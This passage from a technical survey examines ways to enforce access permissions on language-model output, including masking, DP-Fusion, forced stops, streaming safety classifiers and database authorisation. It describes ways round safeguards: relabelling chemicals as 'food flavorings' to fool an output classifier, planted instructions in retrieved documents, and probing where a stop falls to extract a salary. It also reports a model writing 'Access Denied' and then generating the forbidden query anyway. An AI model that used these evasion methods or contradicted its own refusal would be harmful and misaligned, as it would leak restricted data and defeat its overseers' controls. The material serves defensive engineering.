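The result is the same as running submodel A with a bias of −3 on "salary", but nobody had to put "salary" on a list. The penalty came from the disagreement between the submodels, and it would disappear for a user whose documents had trained both submodels on pay.

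Segal and colleagues define a token's exposure as the ratio of its relative probability in the combined model to its relative probability in a submodel. They prove that when the system keeps the smaller value, no token's exposure over either submodel can exceed the square root of a measure of how much the two submodels disagree on average. They also prove that no other way of combining the submodels can guarantee a lower limit. In the example, the limit is about 2.1. With a real vocabulary, the limit should usually be low, since two models trained on similar kinds of text agree about most tokens.

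DOMBA was tested on recipes and film reviews, with each kind of dish or each film treated as an access level. The highest exposure observed across DOMBA and two simpler variants was 4.69, compared with 13 billion for an ordinary average of two submodels. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, on new documents that the user is allowed to read. The attack score is the probability that an attacker's test ranks a real secret above a decoy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

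| System | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, reviews | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model per access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | – | – |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA predicts permitted text almost as well as the unprotected model and leaks much less restricted information. Segal and colleagues tested it on a 2018 model with 117 million parameters, because newer models had probably already been trained on text about the films in the test. The results are therefore weak evidence of how large current models would behave.

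The bound limits how far the combined model can go beyond its submodels, but it doesn't bring any token's probability to zero. The attack score of 0.62 on reviews shows that some information still leaks. The bound also applies to one token at a time, so exposure can multiply across the tokens of a long name. Most importantly, it doesn't protect a secret that appears in both submodels' training data. If pay figures appear in the finance department's documents and also in an email thread in the other group, both submodels learn them and the smaller value is still high. Segal and colleagues hypothesise that organisations can usually separate their documents cleanly.

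### DP-Fusion: a limit on what the prompt can reveal

DOMBA deals with secrets in the training data. In many systems the restricted text is in the prompt. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *DP-FUSION*, handle this with a single model that they run at least twice for every token. One run reads the document with its sensitive passages replaced by placeholders, and gives the probabilities p_pub. Another reads it with sensitive passages included, and gives p_priv. The software then draws the next token from a mixture:

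p = λ × p_priv + (1 − λ) × p_pub

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At each step, the software looks for the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of p_pub. It measures the distance with the Rényi divergence of order 2, which for two distributions P and Q is:

D₂(P‖Q) = ln Σ P(x)² / Q(x)

The divergence must stay under the limit in both directions. It never falls as the weight λ rises, so the software can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the search interval.

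Suppose a name has a probability of 0.01 after the redacted document and 0.90 after the full one, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. With a limit of 0.10, the largest permitted λ is about 0.036, which gives the name a probability of 0.042. With a limit of 0.01, its probability is 0.020. Compared with the full document, the limit of 0.10 acts like a bias of −5.3 on the name. When the sensitive text makes no difference to the next token, λ is 1 and there is no penalty.

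When a document has several groups of sensitive text, such as names and dates, the software makes a separate mixture for each group and averages them. This takes one model run for the redacted version and one for each group. The runs can happen in parallel, so the delay is small, but memory and computation grow with the number of groups.

The guarantee takes the form of differential privacy. For any set of possible outputs, adding the sensitive text to the document can multiply its probability by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With a single group and a divergence limit of 2β per token, the bound for an output of T tokens comes to:

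ε = 4βT + ln(1/δ)

The bound grows with every token. For 900 tokens, ε is 24.9 at the strictest limit that Thareja and colleagues tested (β = 0.005) with their δ of 0.001. Their tests used several groups, which lowers ε, and they report average values from 16 at the strictest setting to 66 at the loosest. An ε of 16 still allows an output to become about nine million times as likely because of the sensitive text. The bound is mathematically valid but far too loose to reassure anyone that a particular name won't leak.

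The measured results are better than the bound suggests. Thareja and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B paraphrase 100 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. An attacker then tried to pick the true names, dates or case numbers from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table shows results for the most successful type of attack, along with perplexity on the original document, which measures how much information the method preserved.

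| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Paraphrase of the redacted document | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.459 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 1.426 | 29.3% |

DP-Fusion does far better than earlier methods with formal guarantees, whose perplexities started at about 4. But it barely improves on deleting the sensitive text. When GPT-4o-mini judged which paraphrase kept more information, it picked the looser DP-Fusion setting over plain redaction 56% of the time and the stricter one 45%. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger advantage in documents with more sensitive text, and report one on medical records.

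The preprint of *DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) has results for the settings in between. Attack success was 25.3% at a limit of 0.05 and 30.7% at 0.06, so small changes in the limit don't reliably lead to more or less leakage. The preprint also includes sample paraphrases of a case brought by a Danish citizen against Denmark. The paraphrase at the strictest limit mentions only "a national" and a government, while the one at the loosest limit refers to the Danish authorities.

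The guarantee covers only the passages that someone has marked as sensitive. The tests used hand-made labels, and Thareja and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf tool missed 3.9% of the personal details in the same documents. The proof also assumes that one group of sensitive text reveals nothing about another, which may not be true if, for example, a person's name can be inferred from their job title.

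Using DP-Fusion to enforce a permission would mean marking the passages this particular user may not read. But if the user may not read them at all, the system can leave them out of the prompt, which reduces their influence to zero with a single run of the model. DP-Fusion makes more sense when a system has to read a text but shouldn't trust it. Thareja and colleagues planted instructions in one of several retrieved documents, and these instructions took over an undefended model at least 90% of the time. When they treated each document as a sensitive group and limited its influence, the attack failed every time at all three limits they report, including one ten times looser than any in the privacy tests.

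## The case for stopping with a forced end-of-sequence token

Hard blocks and soft biases both let the model write something else instead. In the payroll example, a user who asked about pay may get an answer about areas and not notice that the question has changed. An agent that can't call the tool it needs may call another one that does something nobody asked for.

The argument for a forced stop is that stopping is safer than producing the wrong output. This applies when the policy permits no continuation or when the text has already moved into restricted material. Masking the next token doesn't remove the tokens before it. Because the model computes each new set of logits from the whole text so far, it will probably continue on the same subject in words that the mask doesn't cover. Stopping limits the damage to what the model has already written, but it also prevents the rest of the answer,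 which may have been harmless.

### How a forced stop works

When the software decides to stop, it sets every logit except that of the EOS token to minus infinity. If z is the EOS logit, the probability of EOS becomes:

exp(z) / exp(z) = 1

In the payroll example, the probability of EOS rises from 0.015 to 1. Temperature, top-k and top-p then make no difference, because only one candidate is left.

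There are several other ways to end an output, and they are easy to confuse with this one.

| Method | What ends the output | Weakness as a permission control |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | The output reaches a set number of tokens | It ignores the content |
| Stop string | A chosen string appears in the text | The model has to write the string first |
| Server abort | The server cancels the request | The model server needs a separate signal from the permission software |
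| Positive bias on EOS | The software happens to draw EOS | It is never certain |
| Forced EOS | EOS is the only candidate left | It looks like a normal ending |

Hugging Face's *generation/logits_process*, which documents the JavaScript version of the Transformers library, lists a "forced EOS" processor, but it forces the end-of-sequence token only when the output reaches its maximum length. A developer who wants to stop generation to enforce a permission has to write that condition separately.

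A positive bias on EOS suits length control better than permissions. The example in NVIDIA's *Control generated text using logits processor* adds an amount to the EOS logit that grows with the number of tokens n:

boost = f × (n / 10)ᵖ

The default for p is 2. With f set to 1, the boost is 1 after 10 tokens and 4 after 20. A boost of 4 would raise the probability of EOS in the payroll example from 0.015 to 0.46, so the assistant would still continue more than half the time. The processor can also apply the boost only after a full stop or a new line, so that the text doesn't end mid-sentence. When the boost is meant to enforce a permission, waiting for the full stop would let the model finish the restricted sentence.

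### End tokens and conflicting rules

Some models have more than one token that ends the output, such as one for the end of a chat turn and another for the end of a document. The processors that Hugging Face documents therefore accept a list of EOS tokens. If a forced stop leaves two of them unmasked, they share the probability and either one ends the output. If the server doesn't treat the forced token as an ending, it adds the token to the text and continues generating.

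Minimum-length settings can also conflict with a forced stop, because they block EOS until the output is long enough. Suppose an answer must have at least 50 tokens and the software tries to stop it at token 30. The length rule sets the EOS logit to minus infinity, the forced stop does the same to every other logit, and the softmax again divides zero by zero. To avoid this, the forced stop should run after every other rule that can block EOS and set the EOS logit to a finite number such as 0, whatever its previous value.

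A grammar causes the same conflict when it blocks EOS until a query is complete. If the forced stop overrides the grammar, the output ends partway through a query, so the grammar no longer guarantees valid output. The server could cancel the request instead. A developer could also add a fixed refusal to the grammar as a complete output, but the model can produce it only from the start, because text that already begins with SELECT can't become the refusal.

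### Stopping on an empty set or a pattern

The most exact reason to stop is that no tokens are allowed. The documentation of micm_nlp, a language-processing package, describes a processor that restricts the output to a list of allowed strings, much as a prefix tree does. If none of the strings matches the text so far, the processor forces the end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

This trigger gives false alarms only when the list contains mistakes, and it acts before the model writes a forbidden token. But the same processor also permits EOS when the model has finished an allowed string, so the EOS token alone doesn't show whether an answer was completed or blocked. The processor has to record the reason for the stop separately.

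Software can also stop generation when the text matches a pattern, such as the format of a card number. Patterns take little computation to check, but they have the same faults as when they are used for hard blocks, and a false match does more harm. If an order number matches the pattern for a bank account number, a hard block changes a few digits, whereas a forced stop ends the answer.

### Classifiers that read the partial output

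Much restricted information has no fixed format. A streaming classifier is a model that scores another model's output as it is written, so the server can stop the output once the score is high enough. These systems usually halt the stream at the server instead of changing logits, but the user sees the same result.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt and another reads the output. The output classifier is a language model with an extra layer that estimates at every token, from the text so far, the probability that the complete output will be harmful. If that probability passes a threshold at any token, the server stops the stream.

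The server can't take back a stop, and the training method reflects this. At token t, the training score combines the current probability, σ(zₜ), with the highest probability so far:

score = (1 − ω) × σ(zₜ) + ω × max σ(z_τ), over every τ up to t

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By the end, harmless text later in an answer can't cancel out one high value near the beginning, so the classifier learns to avoid false spikes.

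The first version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for normal use. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both figures cover the prompt and output classifiers together, so they don't show how often the system cut off an answer midway. The model alone failed on 14% of a sample of attacks from human testers. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

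Testers later found a way around an output classifier that doesn't see the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got models to call chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answers look harmless by themselves. A user could try the same on the payroll assistant by asking for each salary as a number of apples. The new system therefore checks the output together with the conversation, in batches of tokens. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, about half the older design's rate of 13 in 695,000.

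This version used 50% more compute than the older one, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that needs little compute. A linear probe, a very simple classifier, reads activations the main model has already computed, and only suspicious conversations go on to a larger classifier. The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic and used one-fortieth of the compute of the version without the first check.

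In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to deciding when to stop, training an openly available classifier to find the token where an answer becomes unsafe. To label the training data, they cut each unsafe answer after every token and had several models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the unsafe part if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that token to be unsafe by itself.

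In 86% of 813 test answers, the first token the classifier flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked. That is good timing for moderation, but the model can output a restricted name or salary before the sentence ends. The streaming version also scored about two points lower on F1 than the version that reads finished text. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe answers the classifier catches.

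Anthropic's classifier predicts how the answer will turn out, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) likewise gives every partial answer a risk score. Prediction allows an earlier stop, but the beginning of an answer is often ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping there may cut off a harmless answer, but waiting may let some of the procedure out.

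HaloGuard 2.0, an open streaming classifier from Astroware AI, could do well in its first round of training by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer, because 97.8% of the unsafe answers in the training set were unsafe from the first token. When tested on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A classifier with this fault could stop the payroll assistant while it was explaining that it can't share salaries. The developers then trained HaloGuard on 106,043 answers aimed at the fault and averaged the old and new weights, which raised its F1 from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false alarms by 38%.

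| System | When it stops | Errors reported | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | One token passes the threshold | Refusals up 0.38 points on real traffic | 23.7% extra computation |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | The second-stage score passes the threshold | 0.05% of real traffic flagged | 40 times less than its own single-stage version |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B streaming version | Two unsafe tokens in a row | F1 of 81.0 on six test sets | Grows roughly in line with length |
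| HaloGuard 2.0 | One token at 0.975, or two in a row at 0.70 | F1 of 83.6 on the same test sets | 0.37 ms per token with 64 streams |

The F1 scores can't be converted into a refusal rate, because the test sets contain far more unsafe answers than ordinary traffic does. Anthropic's figures are more useful for judging whether users would tolerate the stops, although they come from the company that built the system and cover a narrow subject.

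Longer answers are more likely to trigger a false stop. In the tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026), a single alarm at any point flags the whole answer, as it would in real use. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the classifier would wrongly stop 0.5% of 500-token answers and 4.9% of 5,000-token answers. Requiring two suspicious tokens in a row reduces false stops but lets one more token through.

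None of these four systems enforces permissions as it stands, because each applies the same policy to everyone. To do so, a classifier would need to take the user's permissions as an input or have a separate version for each role. Lenin and colleagues mention other classifiers that accept a written policy at run time, but those read only finished answers.

A system can also respond to an alarm by retrying instead of stopping. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that holds back 40 tokens, goes back when the classifier flags them, and tries again up to five times. The share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judge model, and the answers also scored higher for quality. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. Retrying gives the user a complete answer, which is a good argument against stopping at the first alarm. But about one answer in seven was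 still unsafe, so a permission system that retries would also need to stop when the retries fail.

### What a stop leaves behind

A forced stop can fall anywhere in a sentence. "You can claim a refund" is misleading if the next words would have been "only with a manager's approval".

Structured output can go wrong in more serious ways. A program reading JSON usually reports an error if the closing bracket is missing, but a partial database command may be valid. Suppose an assistant is writing DELETE FROM employees WHERE id = 7 and the stop comes just before WHERE. The fragment is a complete command that deletes every employee record. A sales query that stops before its condition on the region returns sales for every region. Software should never run a fragment, even if it passes a syntax check.

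A stop also can't recall text that the server has already sent, so even a small delay can expose a salary, which takes only a few tokens. During tests of Anthropic's first version, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. One tester's report looked like a complete defeat of the system until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this bug.

The application then has to decide what to do with the fragment. Returning it makes sense for ordinary prose if the part already written is permitted and the user can see that the answer is incomplete. Discarding it is safer for queries and tool calls, but a program may mistake the empty response for a network fault and resend the request, which gives the model another chance to leak.

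With a fixed refusal, like the one PCC-SQL returns, the user learns what happened, and the message can't contain restricted data because a person wrote it in advance. Software can produce the refusal through the logits. One processor in NVIDIA's *dynamo.logits_processing* forces a set sequence of tokens and then EOS. Each request needs its own copy because the processor tracks its position in the sequence. However, the forced tokens would come after whatever the model had already written, so the user might see half a query followed by a refusal. It is cleaner for the application to replace the whole output with the refusal and pass the reason for the stop to other programs in a separate field.

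### What the stopping point reveals

The point where an output stops can reveal a secret. Suppose a colleague called Maria earns 61,000, and the software stops any output that contains this figure. A user who suspects this can ask the assistant to count up from 50,000 in steps of 1,000. The output ends after 60,000, so the user learns Maria's salary.

Replacing the fragment with a fixed refusal hides exactly where generation stopped but still reveals whether the restricted figure was in the output. The user can ask for one range of numbers at a time and halve the range after each response. Ten requests are enough to find one value among 1,000. The delay before a refusal also shows roughly how far the model got.

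A hard block on the figure has the same weakness, since the assistant would skip 61,000 or write something odd in its place. This happens because the trigger depends on the secret value. If the software instead stops any query that names the salary column, it behaves the same way whatever Maria earns. The user still learns that the column is restricted, but most companies can accept that.

### Stopping early compared with restricting the choice

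Grammars and allowlists usually control both where an output ends and which tokens it may contain, so a test that turns on either constraint measures both effects together. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) separated the two effects when testing whether models decline to call a tool when none is suitable.

Lee used 200 queries, each in two versions. In one version, the right tool was among ten candidates. In the other, Lee's source had removed it, and the correct answer was "None". Three sizes of the Qwen3 model answered in three conditions, with the same prompt each time:

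- free generation, with up to 256 tokens
- free generation that stopped at the first new line
- one line again, but with only the ten tool names and "None" allowed

The models took the test in English and Korean, with five runs per item, for a total of 36,000 requests. The table shows how often they correctly declined, in percent.

| Model and language | Free | Early stop | Early stop and restricted choice |
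|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 |

For the smallest model in Korean, the early stop lowered the score by 20 points and the restricted choice raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the first and last columns makes the constraint appear to have had almost no effect. Across all six rows, the restriction turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. In 545 of those cases the output had previously contained no readable answer, so the gain didn't come from better judgement.

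The early stop did little harm to the largest model's refusals and, when a suitable tool was available, raised its accuracy in choosing one from 12.9% to 66.6% in English. Without the stop, this model tended to name several tools, which Lee counted as wrong. Restricting the choice of tool as well made all three models better at picking a suitable one than they were in free generation.

Lee's early stop is only a rough stand-in for a forced EOS, because it always came at the first new line, whatever the text contained, and involved no permissions. Lee also gave the models raw text prompts instead of the chat format they were trained for, and found that the chat format produced far fewer unreadable answers. The losses from stopping early may therefore be smaller in a normal chat system. Larger models may also behave differently.

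The study still gives two reasons to be careful. First, a stop can cut the model off before it has clearly declined, so the application should supply the refusal itself. Second, restricting the model to a list of permitted answers made correct refusals less common in four of the six rows, by up to 24 points, even though "None" was always on the list. A developer who adds a refusal option to an allowlist therefore can't assume that the model will choose it. If the policy already rules out every tool that could do the job, the software should stop the output instead of leaving the choice to the model.

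## The case for checking finished output

Masks, penalties and forced stops act before anyone knows how the output will end. A post-generation filter lets the model finish, then passes, edits or refuses the result, or has the model try again.

The main reason to check output after it is finished is that meaning often depends on the whole text. Suppose a user is allowed to see Tom's salary but not Maria's. The payroll assistant writes that Tom earns 61,000 and, two paragraphs later, that Maria earns the same as Tom. Neither sentence gives a figure for Maria's salary, but a reader can work it out by combining them, and so can a checker that has the complete answer.

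A filter also works with hosted models that don't expose their logits, because it needs only the output text. PCC-SQL changes logits, so Miyamoto and colleagues could run it only on open models. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 only with methods that write a prompt or check the output.

A company can also audit a filter separately from the model by running the filter on thousands of stored outputs. It can keep the same filter when it changes models, whereas developers have to rebuild a token mask for each model with a different vocabulary.

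### Redaction, refusal and retries

Redaction replaces the restricted part of a finished text with a placeholder and keeps the rest. It suits a long report with one forbidden figure, but the remaining text can still reveal that figure. For example, a user who knows Tom's salary can work out Maria's from "Maria earns [removed], which is 5,000 more than Tom". Redaction also works poorly for queries and tool calls, because deleting a column or a condition produces a different command from the one the user asked for.

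Queries have a formal grammar, so ordinary software can check them against an exact policy and refuse any that break it:

1. The software parses the query. If it can't, it refuses.
2. It lists every table and column the query uses, including those in conditions and sorting. It replaces abbreviations with full names and expands `SELECT *` into the columns it stands for.
3. It compares the list with what the user may read, and refuses if anything is missing from the user's permissions.

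Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, write this rule as a formula. Let tab(y) be the tables that query y uses and col(y, t) the columns it uses from table t. User u may read the tables Tᵤ and, within each table, the columns Cᵤ(t). The query complies if:

tab(y) ⊆ Tᵤ, and col(y, t) ⊆ Cᵤ(t) for every table t in tab(y)

A query that returns only names but sorts them by salary fails this test, because salary is among its columns.

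Instead of refusing at once, the software can tell the model what was wrong and ask it to try again. Without that feedback, a model at a temperature of zero will normally write the same query again, because it receives the same prompt. Sampling may produce a different query, but perhaps not a good one. If each attempt names the salary column with a probability of 0.831 and otherwise passes, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is 0.831ⁿ. With one attempt and three retries, that is 48%, and the assistant generates about 3.1 queries per request on average. However, retrying without feedback keeps the permitted queries in the model's original proportions, which masking can distort.

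The safety of retries depends on the accuracy of the check, because each retry is another chance to miss a violation. If the checker misses 5% of violations, a system that allows one attempt leaks in 4.2% of requests, while one that allows four attempts leaks in 12.1%.

### Authorisation at the database or tool

The system that carries out an action is the last point where it can be checked. Under the security principle of complete mediation, that system should check every access to a resource against the policy, with no way around the check. Earlier approval by the model or a filter doesn't replace this check.

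The payroll database can do this if the assistant connects under the user's own account. In PostgreSQL, for instance, an administrator can let a user read the name and department columns of an employee table but not the salary column.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, advises developers of language model applications to let the database or other system that receives a request decide whether the action is allowed, rather than leaving that decision to the model. The receiving system should check every request that arrives through one of the model's tools. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app makers much the same advice.

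The check also has to use the right account. OWASP describes a tool that should read only the current user's documents but connects with an account that can read everyone's. The document store can check every request from this tool and still leak other users' documents, because it checks the account's rights instead of the user's. OWASP therefore recommends that each action run in the current user's context, with the fewest privileges it needs.

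OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks in August. Excessive agency, the risk that the mediation advice addresses, rose from sixth to third, according to security vendor Invicti's post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The post quotes the new edition's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build a system in which nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced with OWASP, also warns against making hidden context, such as a system prompt, the only control on authorisation.

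Some tools have no permission system of their own. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that doesn't define how to decide whether a particular call should run. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* presents an open-source layer between the agent and the tool servers that allows each call, denies it or asks for approval. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks through which agent platforms can enforce such policies, so the same rules work in different frameworks. A layer like this checks every call only if the agent has no other route to the tool.

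Relying on the database alone can be wasteful, because an agent may keep rewriting a query that the database will never accept. Klisura and colleagues simulated 2,000 requests with up to three retries each. An agent that tried to run its queries without considering permissions made 5,168 model calls and averaged 4.4 seconds per request. An agent that checked the policy first made 2,734 calls and averaged 0.5 seconds.

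### Streamed text and buffered actions

The main weakness of checking finished output is that many assistants stream their text. By the time a whole-text check can start, the user has read the answer. The server can hold some text back in a buffer, but the user then has to wait. If the server holds n tokens and the model writes r tokens a second, the first word arrives later by about:

delay = n / r

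At 50 tokens a second, holding back 20 tokens delays the text by 0.4 seconds. The delay occurs only at the start, because the text then appears at its normal speed.

| Text held back | Tokens | Delay at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| A short buffer | 20 | 0.4 s |
| The first 18% of a 500-token answer | 90 | 1.8 s |
| The whole 500-token answer | 500 | 10 s |

The checker's running time adds to the user's wait. If it can check one batch of text while the model writes the next, the user notices only the first wait.

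Even with a buffer of only 20 tokens, the checker can reread everything the model has written so far. In the example of Tom and Maria, it could release the sentence about Tom and still catch the one about Maria. The buffer only has to be long enough for the checker to detect a violation before it releases the decisive words.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back one sentence at a time. Its classifier reads the answer up to the end of the latest sentence while the model writes the next one, and the server releases only sentences that have passed. The classifier detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. That is a high false alarm rate for an office assistant, and detecting a leak one sentence late does not help if the first sentence contained a confidential salary.

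A safety checker can be much less accurate when it judges an answer before it is finished. On the researchers' own test set, WildGuard, an older safety classifier, had an F1 of 95.4 when it read complete answers. When it judged the same kind of answer after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, got better results by training a classifier on partial answers. It reached an F1 above 0.95, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, using on average the first 18% of the tokens. The 1.8-second wait in the table would be bearable. But the subject of a harmful answer is often clear early, whereas a restricted salary can be the last word of an otherwise permitted answer.

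Actions such as database queries don't have this problem. A database can't run a query until it is complete, so waiting for the last token adds no delay beyond the check itself, and parsing a short query is much quicker than generating one. If the check fails, the software can discard the query before it has any effect. The problem returns only if the application displays the query as the model writes it, because the user is then reading streamed text.

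### A second model as the verifier

When developers have no program that can apply a policy, they can ask a second model to judge the output. Klisura and colleagues tested this on database queries by adding permissions to Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases. The Spider version has 153 databases and about 19,600 questions, and the BIRD version has 80 databases and about 35,800. Each database has four roles, from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables. A deterministic program worked out whether each role could get an answer to each question, and the researchers compared the model's decisions with those results.

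They compared three approaches:

- **Prompting:** one model receives the policy and the question, and either writes a query or refuses.
- **Generator and verifier:** one model writes a query without seeing the policy. A second lists the tables and columns in the query and decides whether the user may run it.
- **Fine-tuning:** a model trained on the Spider version writes the query or refuses by itself.

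The table shows F1 for refusals, out of 100. The prompts for the first two approaches contained no worked examples.

| Model | Spider: prompting | Spider: verifier | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: prompting | BIRD: verifier | BIRD: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.7 | 87.7 | – | 70.1 | 85.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 83.2 | 88.3 | – | 75.7 | 85.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 71.3 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 63.3 | 83.9 | 64.6 |
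| Mistral, 7B | 59.9 | 87.4 | 93.3 | 55.2 | 81.6 | 66.3 |

The verifier improved every model here, but much of the gain for the weaker models seems to come from using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. When the models checked their own queries on Spider, Mistral's F1 was 66.1, and Llama's was 65.6, lower than with prompting alone. With worked examples in the prompts, the verifier lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 on Spider from 83.2 to 77.5. Letting the models reason before deciding helped. Without that step, the score for GPT-4o-mini with a verifier fell from 87.7 to 79.8.

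Fine-tuning gave the best refusals on Spider, and the fine-tuned Mistral also wrote correct queries for 75.6% of permitted requests, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4o-mini with a verifier. But both fine-tuned models did much worse on BIRD, which they hadn't been trained on. A company whose tables and roles change often would therefore have reason to prefer a verifier.

Longer policies made every approach less reliable. Klisura and colleagues divided the BIRD policies into short, medium and long groups, averaging about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. With GPT-4o-mini as both generator and verifier, F1 fell from 90.4 to 78.7 and then 69.0. With prompting and worked examples, it fell from 80.9 to 71.1 and then 63.0. The fine-tuned Mistral's F1 fell from 76.9 on short policies to 66.0 on medium ones. Its reported F1 on long policies can't be right, because it is higher than both precision and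 recall, and F1 should lie between them.

The study also reports that leakage with the verifier rose from 5.5% for short policies to 17.3% for medium and 33.0% for long ones. The last figure conflicts with the recall in the same row, which implies that the verifier refused 97.4% of the requests it should have. The leakage figures would make sense if they counted permitted requests that the system refused by mistake, or if the precision and recall described permits instead of refusals. Either way, the verifier made many more mistakes with long policies, but these numbers don't show whether it let more data out or blocked more legitimate work.

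Some errors would matter even with a good verifier. Mistral sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then generated the forbidden query anyway. An application that runs any SQL it finds in the response would leak data, unless the database also checked the query.

### Exact checks and model judges

Louf objected that generating first and checking later gives a probabilistic "will not" instead of a "cannot". Miyamoto and colleagues similarly describe earlier methods for database queries as enforcing policy "stochastically". This criticism is fair when a model judges the output, but not when a parser applies an exact policy.

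Let L again be the set of permitted outputs. If a program releases an output only when it is in L, every released output is in L, however the model behaves. The model's randomness affects only whether the user gets an answer or a refusal. This guarantee is as strong as a mask's, and it likewise depends on correct code and a correctly written policy.

In one example from Klisura and colleagues, a user who is not allowed to read salaries asks for the average salary in each department. A single model with the policy in its prompt still wrote a query containing `AVG(e.salary)`. The verifier model caught it, but another model, or the same one with a longer policy, might have missed it. A parser would always find the salary column in that query.

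A parser can still be wrong if it reads a query differently than the database does. For example, a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, may show salaries under another name. A parser that doesn't know how the view was built will let a query on it through. Authorisation in the database avoids this mismatch because the same software interprets the query and enforces the permissions, although an administrator can still grant access to the wrong view.

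There is no parser that can check whether a paragraph reveals Maria's salary, so a model has to judge, and it isn't reliable even when it reads the whole text. When Yu and colleagues gave seven safety checkers complete answers, the best averaged an F1 of 88.7 across five test sets, and GPT-5.5, without special training, averaged 86.1. These tests covered harmful content. A model judging permissions would also have to know what each user is allowed to see and what they already know.

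Developers can combine the two kinds of check without letting the weaker one override the stronger. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a deterministic policy engine that fails closed, meaning it blocks an action if an error occurs during the check. Classifiers and model judges can supply evidence to the engine, but separate rules produce the verdict. For the payroll assistant, a developer could write those rules so that a classifier or model judge can block an answer but can never release a query that the parser has rejected.

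## Which permissions a token rule can capture, and where it fails

Token rules, like parsers, can check names but not meaning. The case for them is therefore strongest for permissions over named things, such as columns, tools and email recipients, and weakest for facts, which a model can state in many ways.

### Names and facts

A mask can exactly enforce a permission over a finite list, such as twenty columns in an employee table, fifty tools available to an agent or a few thousand addresses in a company directory. Long lists aren't much of an obstacle. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* reports that 100% of its outputs were valid. Its software works out before generation which tokens can follow at each point in the list, so it only has to look them up at each step.

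The list can also change while the model writes. In *LEGIT* (2026), a model fills a page by writing the identifiers of stores and items. The allowed identifiers differ between requests, each can be used only once per page, and the store the model picks determines which items it can list. Permissions can work the same way. The database an agent picks determines which tables it may read, and an agent that may email each customer once should lose each address after using it. The software then has to work out the allowed set at every step, because it can't prepare the whole rule in advance.

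When the control procedure in *LEGIT* finds no eligible identifiers left, it falls back to everything the grammar allows. That would be a mistake for permissions, because the fallback would include the names the policy had just removed.

Facts are harder to block. Suppose the policy says that a user may not learn that Maria earns 61,000 a year. The software can block that string, but the model could write 61k, sixty-one thousand, or about 5,083 a month. No list can cover every version, because the model can add any number to the salary and write both the sum and the number it added. The rule also blocks the string in harmless sentences, such as one about a town with 61,000 residents.

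Even a permission over names is usually meant to protect something behind the name.

| Permission | What a token rule can enforce | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Read only these columns | The column names in the query | The same data under another name |
| Use only these tools | The tool name in the call | What a general-purpose tool does with its input |
| Email only these people | The addresses in the recipient field | Who receives mail sent to a group address |
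| Don't reveal Maria's salary | The absence of "61,000" | Rewording, arithmetic and comparisons |

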